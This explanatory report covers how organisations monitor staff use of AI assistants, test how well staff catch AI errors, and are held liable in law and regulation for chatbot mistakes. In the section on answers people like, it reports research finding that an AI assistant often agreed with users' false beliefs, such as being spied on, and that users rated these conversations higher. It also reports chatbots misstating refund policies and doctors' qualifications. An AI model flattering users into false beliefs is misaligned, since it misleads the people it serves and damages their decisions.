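Most of the other measures have the same problem as quotas. Mondaq's *If AI Can Measure Everything, What Should We Actually Reward?* points out that a measure changes people's behaviour once it affects their pay. INFORMS's *When Does Artificial Intelligence Trigger Employees to “Game the System”?* (2025) describes Uber drivers who coordinated their logins and logouts to trigger higher prices. The drivers needed to know only which data the company's algorithm collected about them, not how it worked.

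A clerk can also learn to game the measures in claims software. If the insurer counts how often he opens the policy, he can open it without reading it. If it records how long he spends on a letter, he can leave the letter on the screen during lunch. If it rewards overrides, he can change a harmless phrase. Liu's behavioural signs would probably become less informative too, because a clerk who knows that pasting looks bad can retype the paragraph. The insurer will learn more from such records if it uses them to improve the software and not to set pay.

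Planted errors are harder to game, because the easiest way for clerks to score well on both right and wrong AI answers is to tell them apart. Clerks who spot a test could still warn the others, so the insurer shouldn't give everyone the same errors.

Detailed monitoring also reduces workers' privacy. The medical-device company's system stored the full text and time of every query, including personal ones. Gong and colleagues linked these records to each employee's job, length of service and demographic details. They used a language model to sort queries by relevance to work, and its results matched human reviewers' judgements well, but it would still misclassify some queries. Gong and colleagues also acknowledge that employees may repeat a question to get a better answer, and counting every repeat as low quality penalises them for this.

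Systems for monitoring how staff use AI can build on software that many firms already have. In an OECD survey that Mondaq cites, 90% of US managers said their firms used at least one software tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, and the average across France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%. These figures include ordinary management software as well as AI, so they don't show how many firms read what staff type into a chatbot.

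Liu's participants agreed to have their clicks and keystrokes recorded for about an hour and a half, and received $25. A clerk can't easily refuse to let his employer record him, and the recording doesn't stop after one session. If he thinks his manager reads his questions, he may avoid asking the assistant anything that makes him look ignorant, or ask on his own phone instead. Planting errors requires much less surveillance, because the insurer only needs to know whether someone caught each one. To measure how well a department checks its letters, it can leave out the clerks' names.

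## Customers, patients and other users outside the organisation

If the insurer puts its AI assistant on its website, the customer with the flooded basement can ask it directly and hire a contractor based on the answer. This saves the clerk's time, but the insurer loses most of its influence over how the customer interprets the answer, because it has no authority over them.

| | Clerk | Customer |
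|---|---|---|
| Training | The insurer can make it a condition of access | The insurer can offer a short video |
| Rules | The insurer can order a check and discipline a clerk who skips it | The insurer can recommend a check in its terms of use |
| Workload | The insurer decides how many letters the clerk has to finish | The insurer can't control how rushed or worried the customer is |
| Planted errors | The insurer can stop the letter before it goes out | The insurer would be misleading a real customer |
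| Result | The insurer has the letter on file | The insurer has the chat, and perhaps a later claim |

What remains is the chatbot's behaviour, the screen around it, the terms of use, and the choice to restrict the service or withdraw it.

The insurer can learn a little about what customers do after a chat by matching chats to claims. If the chatbot wrongly told a customer that a loss was covered, the refused claim will reveal the error. But a customer who was wrongly told that a loss was not covered may never make a claim, and the insurer would then have nothing to match with the chat.

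The customer has more reason than the clerk to check the answer but is worse at checking. Suppose the chatbot is wrong 2% of the time, a mistake would cost the customer a £3,000 contractor's bill, and customers who read their policy find 30% of errors. A check is then worth £18 to the customer, compared with £1.60 to the clerk in the earlier example. That could justify spending an hour of the evening on the check, but customers would still miss seven out of ten errors.

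### Patients who leave out the important fact

A model capable of the right answer can still give a wrong one if the user leaves out an important fact. Bean, Payne and colleagues published a randomised trial on this in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, with 1,298 members of the public and ten medical scenarios written by doctors. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes one scenario, in which a young man has a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, such as see a GP or go to hospital. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used their usual resources, such as online searches. Blanchard and colleagues give the main results.

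| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right next step | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group on either measure.

Participants often didn't know what to tell the model, the models gave very different answers to slightly different questions, and many replies mixed good advice with bad. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information and that the models sometimes produced misleading information, according to Nature Asia (2026).

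In the formula near the start, the insurer sets the error rate *e* when it chooses a model. But when a chatbot relies on the user's description, *e* also depends on the user. A hospital that buys a model because it scored 95% on written cases therefore doesn't know how often the model will be right for its patients.

The models account for more of the failure on the second measure, the choice of next step. A participant who received the model's best answer and followed it would still have chosen the wrong step in more than four cases out of ten.

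Participants were also acting out an illness. Real patients can report symptoms that no script mentions, but they may be in pain or frightened, so the trial could have overstated or understated the problem. The three models are now several generations old, and no one seems to have repeated the trial with current models and human participants.

The closest recent evidence is *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026), which tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026 on four scripted patient cases that open with a vague message. In one, a vomiting patient suspects food poisoning. It emerges only later that the patient has diabetes and skipped an insulin injection, which could mean a life-threatening emergency. The researchers ran each case with and without an added instruction for the model to ask a few key questions before giving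 advice, correct unsafe plans, direct the patient to the right level of care and summarise the facts for a clinician.

| | No instruction | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| First reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| First reply asked at least three questions about urgency | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| First reply to the vomiting patient asked about chronic illness or medication | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
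| Conversation included a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Giving advice before asking questions is not always unsafe, and the models without the instruction still corrected eight of the nine dangerous plans that patients mentioned. But a patient who reads a few lines about fluids and bland food may close the chat before reaching the questions.

The instruction is useful to a hospital because it changes how the chatbot behaves, so patients don't need to learn anything first. Even with the instruction, two of the three models failed to ask the vomiting patient about illness or medication at the start. The study ran each combination only once, and its 12 results per column come from four cases, so it shows that these outcomes are possible but can't establish how common they are.

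An insurer could do the same by having its chatbot ask where the water came in before discussing cover. The customer knows the answer but has no reason to think it matters.

### Teaching people who don't have to listen

An organisation can also try to teach the public which questions not to ask a chatbot. Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested a short animation and a set of images on Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education (*Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*). The analysis covered 592 people, who rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT about various health problems.

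| | Intention to ask in higher-risk situations, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| No educational material | 3.12 |
| Images | 2.69 |
| Animation | 2.42 |

Both kinds of material significantly lowered people's intention to ask in higher-risk situations, and the animation lowered it more. Neither changed their intention to ask in lower-risk situations. This result is better than general caution, which would have put people off harmless questions too, and it supports the idea that people can learn to be wary of one type of content.

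But people don't always do what they intend to. Someone who means to call a doctor about chest pain may still open ChatGPT at two in the morning, when the surgery is closed and their phone is nearby. Participants in the trial said whether they would consult ChatGPT, so the trial also doesn't show how they would treat its answer.

The benefit depends on what people do instead of using a chatbot. In Bean's trial, people who used their usual resources did about as well as those with a chatbot, so swapping ChatGPT for a web search might achieve little, though calling a doctor would probably help. Trial participants watch the animation because it is part of the study, but a hospital can only put it on its website, where patients may not watch it.

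### Answers that people like

Customers can leave, which limits how much friction an organisation can add. They may also prefer the conversations that serve them badly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users a false picture of reality, or in which users handed moral judgements or important personal decisions to the AI.

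Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% on health, but in less than 1% on software development.

The AI rarely invented facts in the conversations that risked distorting beliefs. More often it agreed with what the user already thought, for example that colleagues or government agencies were spying on them.

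To see how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs up, compared with average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe risk to beliefs, judgements or actions | Higher |
| User appeared to adopt a false belief | Higher |
| User appeared to act against their own values on the AI's advice | Lower |

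The last group often contained signs of regret, such as a user complaining about an AI-drafted message they had sent. People who had adopted a false belief generally didn't know it was false, so they saw no reason to complain.

The ratings don't prove that people prefer to be misled. Users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. But other research suggests the same preference. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer and trust models that agree with them. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people enjoyed searching with a language model more, even when their decisions were less accurate.

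An insurer that judges its chatbot by customer satisfaction could therefore make it worse. A customer who asks "The storm flooded my basement, so I'm covered, aren't I?" will probably be happier with a yes than with questions about the drains. The customer gives the chat a thumbs up that evening, weeks before the insurer refuses the claim. If the insurer uses ratings at all, it should compare them with the correct answers in a sample of chats.

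### A refund the airline refused

An organisation can end up paying when a customer relies on a wrong answer from its chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

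Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied within the 90 days and sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still refused the refund. Moffatt took the case to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, which decided it in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood the airline to be saying that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

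The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was on the linked page. The tribunal replied that Air Canada had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. A customer who sees two conflicting statements from the same company can't tell which one is wrong, and Moffatt had no reason to look for a conflict.

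The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it made an inaccurate statement without reasonable care, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

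Air Canada never told the Civil Resolution Tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, though many companies cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as a warning about generative AI. The case also leaves open whether contract terms could have protected the airline, because Air Canada relied on its published conditions but didn't submit the relevant part.

### Disclaimers and terms of use in court

Later rulings differ on how much a company can expect of its users. In May 2026 a higher regional court in Hamm, Germany, ruled against a cosmetic clinic whose chatbot had described its two directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a qualification neither had. According to the judgment, which the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, the clinic argued that people know chatbots make mistakes and would look at the doctors' accurate profiles on the website anyway.

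The judges found no basis for assuming that people check a chatbot's answers. They thought many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's because machines seem less prone to error, and that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot its customers distrusted. They cited no research for this view of consumers. Experiments on how much people trust AI give mixed results, but most support the narrower point that people often don't check its answers.

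The clinic also said that its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the clinic's own, accurate material, but this defence failed too. According to Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026), a company that uses a chatbot on its site bears the risk of hallucination, at least under unfair competition law. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) considers the ruling consistent with *Moffatt*. Both companies lost, but under different tests. Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care, so a more careful company could win under that test, whereas the German court treated the false statement as the clinic's own act.

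Google made a similar argument about users two weeks later, in a Munich case over its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. Some had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google said users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The court replied that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse the company that made it.

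Checking the links would often not have helped much. In an analysis that The Decoder cites, the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct answers in AI Overviews. In the Munich case, none of the sources connected the publishers with the scams. The publishers were also not the users, so even a perfect warning to readers would not have meant that the publishers had agreed to anything. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, notes that the summary carried no visible warning, so the court did not have to decide what difference one would have made.

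A Chinese court gave a company credit for warning its users. A man asked an AI app about a university, and it invented a campus and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, so he sued the developer. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim. According to the lawyers Song and Wang, this was partly because the developer had reminded users that the content might be inaccurate and had used common technical measures to improve accuracy. Sixth Tone reports that the court treated the AI's output as a service and not a product, so the user had to prove both fault and actual harm. Neither side appealed, and the judgment is final, according to Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG.

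| Court | Who ran the AI | What the false answer was about | What the claimant wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2024 | Airline | Its own refund policy | Compensation | Airline pays |
| Hamm, 2026 | Clinic | Its own doctors | An order to stop | Clinic must stop; appeal allowed |
| Munich, 2026 | Google | Two other companies | An order to stop | Google must mostly stop; not final |
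| Hangzhou, 2025–26 | AI developer | A university | Compensation | Developer not liable |

Besides its warning, the Hangzhou case differs from the others in that the developer was answering a question about somebody else's university, while the airline and the clinic were describing their own business, which they are well placed to get right. Moffatt could also show a receipt for the loss. An insurer should therefore be slow to conclude from Hangzhou that a warning under its chatbot would protect it when the chatbot misstates the insurer's own policy.

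None of these cases tested a clear warning beside a company's false statement about its own service. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that disclosure gives organisations only limited protection. Singapore Law Watch's *Chatbot glitches*, an opinion piece, argues that a standard term denying responsibility for AI errors would probably fail in Singapore as unreasonable, because the courts there have already made clear that relying on unchecked AI is negligent.

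The experiments on general warnings suggest another problem with giving companies credit for issuing them. If a warning hardly changes what people do, it can protect the company in court while leaving customers about as exposed as before. Terms of use probably protect customers even less, since they have to find and read them first. A company can state in its terms that a medical chatbot is not for emergencies, but a patient with chest pain can still ask it about the pain.

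The wording of a customer's question may also matter. The Hamm judges said that the questioner in their case had used neutral wording, and left open whether a company would be liable for a false answer caused by a leading question. Chatbots readily agree with people, so a later case may well depend on this point. Excusing the company would be hard on customers, who ask leading questions because they hope for a particular answer.

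### Restricting or withdrawing the service

An organisation that can't make customers check its chatbot's answers can stop the chatbot from answering. The clinic in the Hamm case switched its chatbot off as soon as it received the consumer association's complaint, then brought it back with an instruction to answer neutrally about specialist titles and a filter that blocked the German word for a specialist doctor. The judges held this against the clinic, reasoning that since the repair had been so easy, the clinic could have made it before launch.

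A restriction works even if the customer is tired, trusting or in a hurry, but it also blocks correct answers. In the earlier example, 60 of the assistant's 1,000 answers about exclusions were wrong. If the assistant passed all 1,000 questions to coverage specialists at £20 per question, and they made no mistakes, the insurer would spend £20,000 to prevent 60 errors. That is worthwhile if an error costs more than about £333 on average, including the customer's losses.

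It is hard to recognise which questions to pass on. The customer with the flooded basement asked about a storm, not an exclusion, so a filter for the word "exclusion" would have missed the question. The insurer would do better to have people handle every question about whether a particular loss is covered, and let the chatbot explain how to file a claim or change an address. That means more referrals, and customers will have to wait for answers the chatbot would mostly have got right.

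In Bean's trial, people without a chatbot did just as well on average as those with one, so withdrawing it would not have left participants worse off overall. Withdrawing a better model, or one used by patients who can't easily reach a doctor, could do real harm. Some patients would also take their questions to a general chatbot. A hospital that closes its own service is no longer responsible for the advice, but it also can no longer make the chatbot ask about diabetes first.

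## What the law asks of organisations

No organisation can guarantee how people will interpret an AI system's answers, and most of the law does not require it to. Lawyers distinguish between obligations of means and obligations of result. An organisation meets an obligation of means by taking suitable measures, even if they don't achieve the intended outcome, but it breaches an obligation of result if the outcome doesn't occur. For example, an insurer's duty to train its clerks is an obligation of means. Its position is closer to an obligation of result if it must compensate a customer for a clerk's careless letter, however well it trained the clerk. Other rules depend on whether a competent person was in charge of a decision and had any real influence over it.

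### Teaching staff about AI

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers and deployers of any AI system. From February 2025, it required them to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" (quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy*, 2025). Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), replaced that wording on 27 July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

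Both versions are obligations of means, which require effort rather than a guaranteed result. Under the old version, an insurer had to do its best but didn't have to promise that every clerk would pass a test. However, the old version set a sufficient level as the target, and the new one sets no target. The table shows how each version would probably apply to an insurer.

| What the insurer did | 2024 text | 2026 text |
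|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Breach | Breach |
| Gave clerks a general video that never mentions the assistant they use | Probably a breach | Probably a breach |
| Ran a suitable course, but most clerks failed the final test | Unclear | Probably complied |
| Ran a suitable course, and one clerk failed the final test | Probably complied | Complied |

A general training video would probably fall short of Article 4 of the EU AI Act because organisations have to consider what their staff already know, where they will use the system and who it will affect. The article covers staff and others who use AI on the organisation's behalf, such as a contractor who writes letters for an insurer at busy times. It does not require the insurer to teach customers who use its website chatbot.

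An insurer can prove that it ran a course more easily than it can prove that anyone learned from it. The European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers*, which gave guidance on the original text, warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough. But Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes Q&A on AI literacy* says organisations did not need certificates to show that staff had completed training, and mentions internal records.

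Interface's policy brief *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) points out that completion records show that training took place, while an assessment could show whether understanding improved. For people who need AI in their jobs, it recommends training on the specific system and a written explanation of how the training fits their roles and risks. It advises against certificates for now because they could encourage box-ticking and untested courses. Existing AI literacy tests also suit offices poorly, since a review that Interface cites found that researchers designed the validated ones for students and the general population.

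An insurer could write its own test on the exclusions in its policies. A good score would show that a clerk knows the exclusions, but not whether he applies that knowledge when 30 letters are waiting. Faulty AI advice misled physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course, and an employer's records would have listed them as well trained.

The AI Act requires EU countries to set penalties for any infringement, but these can include warnings and other non-monetary measures. An insurer that neglects Article 4 therefore won't necessarily be fined.

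### How the literacy duty survived

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the new regulation, would have removed this duty from organisations and instead required the Commission and EU countries to encourage them to teach their staff. An insurer that taught its clerks nothing would then have complied with Article 4. The Commission argued that a single duty for every kind of organisation was ineffective and put an extra burden on smaller companies.

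The Commission expected this change to save businesses €222.75 million a year, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a European Parliament research service briefing (Niestadt, 2026). That was just over half of the maximum annual savings of €429.5 million it expected from all its changes to the AI Act. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. Telecommunications companies supported the change to Article 4, while the consumer organisation BEUC and a committee representing European doctors opposed it. The EU's data protection authorities also objected, and recommended that any new duty on governments should add to the duty on organisations, not replace it (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

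Parliament sided with the critics, voting 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, for amendments that included a direct duty to improve staff's AI literacy, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The final law was a compromise that kept a direct duty but dropped the target of a sufficient level of literacy and added the sentence about not guaranteeing any individual's literacy.

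The reasons in the final law also differ from the Commission's. The European Parliament and Council wrote that a strict duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy would not suit every organisation, and did not repeat the Commission's claim that a general duty was ineffective. Businesses will presumably save less than the Commission estimated, because they still have to do something. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

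### A competent person in charge

The AI Act sets stricter rules for systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, also includes assessing risks and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. An assistant that answers a clerk's questions about flood cover is therefore probably not high-risk, but a system that helps decide what a customer pays for health insurance would be.

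According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or both. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign suitable people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also tell people when they use such a system to make or help make decisions about them.

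An inspector can check some of this from documents or by looking at the system. The rest depends on assumptions about how people behave.

| What the Act requires | What an inspector can verify | What the requirement assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers can understand the system's limits | The instructions describe those limits | Overseers read and remember them |
| Overseers can remain aware of automation bias | Training and screens mention it | Aware people are less prone to it |
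| Overseers can interpret the output correctly | The system provides tools for interpreting it | Overseers use the tools and draw the right conclusion |
| Overseers can disregard or override the output | The system has an override, and staff may use it | Overseers notice when they should use it |
| Overseers have competence, training, authority and support | Qualifications, job descriptions and training records | Overseers can apply their skills under pressure |

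The assumption about automation bias is the weakest. Skitka's students knew their automated aid could make mistakes, yet they followed most of its false directives. General warnings about AI have also had weak and mixed effects. Adding a paragraph on automation bias to a manual may help a provider satisfy Article 14 without making anyone better at catching errors.

The provider has to enable overseers to interpret the output correctly, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, but it does not have to show that they do. Good design can still help overseers interpret the output, for example by showing the relevant evidence next to it on the screen.

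Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers the "necessary support" as well as training. It doesn't set a minimum time per case, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, but a health insurer that gave its overseer nine seconds for each decision would struggle to argue that this was adequate support. Interface recommends that organisations assess and document the competence of people who operate or oversee high-risk systems, and review the assessment every year or whenever the system changes.

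Neither article explicitly requires a deployer to measure how many wrong outputs its overseers catch. A provider could fill this gap by including a test with planted errors in its instructions, which deployers have to follow. Banks and insurers could be an exception for monitoring, because they can meet that duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law.

For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 of the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate confirmation matters as much as the number of people. If each person independently caught 70% of false matches, 9% would get past both, compared with 30% if the second person simply trusted the first.

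None of these high-risk rules apply yet. The 2026 regulation postponed them for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules will cover systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using an older credit scoring system for years without having to assign anyone to oversee it under Article 26.

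### When a person only appears to decide

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. A decision may still count as solely automated even if a person signs it off. The article allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. Under the exceptions for contracts and consent, people must still be able to ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

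In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered what "solely" means in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

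The Court of Justice was concerned that people would otherwise have no effective protection, because the lender could not explain a score that SCHUFA had calculated, and SCHUFA would not have had to justify the lender's formal decision. The ruling means that the organisation supplying an output can be responsible for a decision if another organisation routinely follows that output. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make it clearer when companies can automate decisions about contracts.

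In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with effect from February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations can now make significant decisions this way more freely, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about such decisions, let them respond and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request.

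An organisation judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was based on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). An insurer, for example, can't rely on a clerk having clicked "approve". The government can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

Clerks may agree with an accurate system after reading every file or without reading any, so a high approval rate doesn't show whether they reviewed the files. The SCHUFA test depends on how strongly the lender relies on the score, so a lender that has good reasons to follow an accurate score could also meet it.

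The insurer would learn more by planting errors. If its clerks stopped 85 out of 100 planted recommendations to refuse valid claims, they would clearly have some influence over the outcome. If they stopped five, the insurer would struggle to argue that their involvement was meaningful. Neither law requires this test, but the result would be better evidence than a signature.

### Whether a clinician can review the advice

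The US applies a similar test to some medical software. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from the rules for medical devices if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as patient records or guidelines, and its recommendations must be for health professionals. It must also let those professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on it.

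The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued revised guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It had previously expected exempt software to offer clinicians a choice of options. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The clinician's ability to review the recommendation now matters more, because the software no longer has to show an alternative.

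Software can pass the test even if most clinicians never review its advice, because the test concerns what the software allows them to do. Most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a source. They were not clinicians, but a busy doctor may have even less time to read. The FDA takes some account of time, because software for urgent decisions may leave a clinician no opportunity to review the advice independently.

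Language models make the condition harder to apply because the reasons in a model's output may not be the ones behind its recommendation. A clinician may be able to judge whether those reasons are medically sound and fit the patient. This check is useful and probably the best available, but it is not a review of how the software produced the recommendation.

This exemption doesn't cover chatbots for patients, because the law limits it to recommendations for professionals. Patients are less able to judge medical reasoning, so it makes sense that being able to read it doesn't replace regulation.

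### A lawyer's duty to check

Professionals can also have a personal duty to verify what they use. The High Court in London set out this duty for lawyers in June 2025, when it decided *Ayinde v. Haringey* together with a second case. In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim against a London council. In the second case, a claim for about £90 million against a bank, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research the client had done with AI.

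The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, so the solicitor could not pass it on to the client. The barrister in the housing case denied using AI, but lawyers must check that the cases they cite exist, regardless of where they found the citations. The court referred the lawyers to their professional regulators but did not start contempt proceedings.

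Lawyers already had plenty of guidance on the risks of AI, but the court found that guidance alone was not enough. It called on leaders, such as managing partners of law firms and heads of barristers' chambers, to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone providing legal services understands and complies with their duties. In future cases of this kind, the court will ask whether those leaders have met their responsibilities.

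A duty to ensure that every lawyer complies goes further than Article 4 of the AI Act, which doesn't require an organisation to guarantee anyone's literacy, let alone their compliance. Taken literally, it would be an obligation of result, which no managing partner could be certain of meeting. A court is more likely to look at what the firm did before the mistake. A firm in Sullivan & Cromwell's position could point to its training and its verification rule, but would also have to explain how it made sure that people followed them.

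The judgment does not prescribe specific measures. A firm could require a named person to open every cited case and save a copy with the page marked, which would be harder to fake than a ticked box. It could also have someone who did not work on the document check a sample of citations each month. Such measures suit legal citations because a reviewer can quickly look up whether they are real. It is harder to check whether a lawyer used good judgement in accepting an AI system's assessment of a claim's strength.

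### Paying for an employee's mistake

An employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake even if it did nothing wrong itself and could not have prevented the mistake. English law calls this vicarious liability, and many other legal systems have something similar. A customer harmed by the mistake has to show that the employee committed a legal wrong, such as negligence, and that the wrong was closely enough connected with the work the employer had authorised.

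An English court applied this principle in *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862). The driver of a horse-drawn bus pulled across the road to block a rival and caused an accident. The company had given its drivers written instructions not to race or obstruct other buses. It was still liable because the driver was doing the job it employed him to do, although in a way it had forbidden.

The same reasoning would apply to the clerk's letter about the flooded basement. The insurer employs him to tell customers what their policies cover. If he carelessly gives a wrong answer and the customer reasonably relies on it, the insurer can't escape liability by showing that it trained him and told him to read the exclusions. That instruction could even help the customer, since a clerk who ignored it will find it hard to argue that he took reasonable care. Training and checks are still worthwhile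 because they reduce the number of wrong letters.

An employer's liability for what its employees do has limits. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an employee who had published colleagues' payroll data online out of a personal grudge. His job gave him access to the data, but he was not doing that job when he leaked it. By contrast, an insurer's clerk who uses a chatbot on his own phone and pastes its answer into a letter to a customer may be breaking the insurer's rules on AI, but he is still trying to answer the customer.

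Vicarious liability also requires that the clerk did something wrong. If he read the exclusions carefully but misunderstood a badly worded one, he may not have been negligent, so the insurer would not be vicariously liable. The customer could still argue that the insurer itself was careless, for example because it gave the clerk too many letters to check or never tested the assistant on exclusions. The customer may not need to show that any employee was careless, since Air Canada had to compensate Moffatt for an answer that came directly from its chatbot.

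## Dividing responsibility between the organisation and the individual

Courts and regulators have only partly settled how an organisation and the people who use its AI system should share responsibility for a mistake. One view is that the individual should answer for it because they made the decision. Another is that the organisation should answer only if it failed to take reasonable measures. A stricter view is that the organisation should answer for the outcome whatever measures it took. The choice also affects how many mistakes happen, because whoever expects to be held responsible has a reason to prevent them.

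One party can pay for a mistake while another takes the blame. For example, an insurer can compensate a customer in full and still reprimand the clerk who skipped a check he had time to do.

### Holding the individual responsible

The clerk chose to send the letter about the flooded basement after reading the assistant's answer. He could have opened the policy first, and he was the last person who could have stopped the mistake. If nobody held him responsible, he would have even less reason to check. Skitka's experiments found less automation bias among people who were accountable for accuracy.

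The main objection is that people often take the blame for systems they barely control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares these people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the blame they absorb protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error.

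Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The plane's angle to the airflow became so steep that the computer rejected its own readings and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly began to lower the nose, the warning came back. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. American news reports still focused on the pilots.

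Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes, and considers it reasonable to hold people accountable because machines can't answer to society. But she objects to blaming only the nearest person and ignoring those who designed the controls or put off the repairs. The nearest person doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to its manufacturer. The technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had already traced it to the software.

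Experiments suggest that people tend to hold a human more responsible for a team's mistake when the other team member is an AI system. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which about 1,800 people were told about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. They weren't told which member had caused it. They assigned the human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI system than when it was a second human, even when they had to imagine being that human. They saw the AI as less free to choose its actions, which seems to explain much of the difference.

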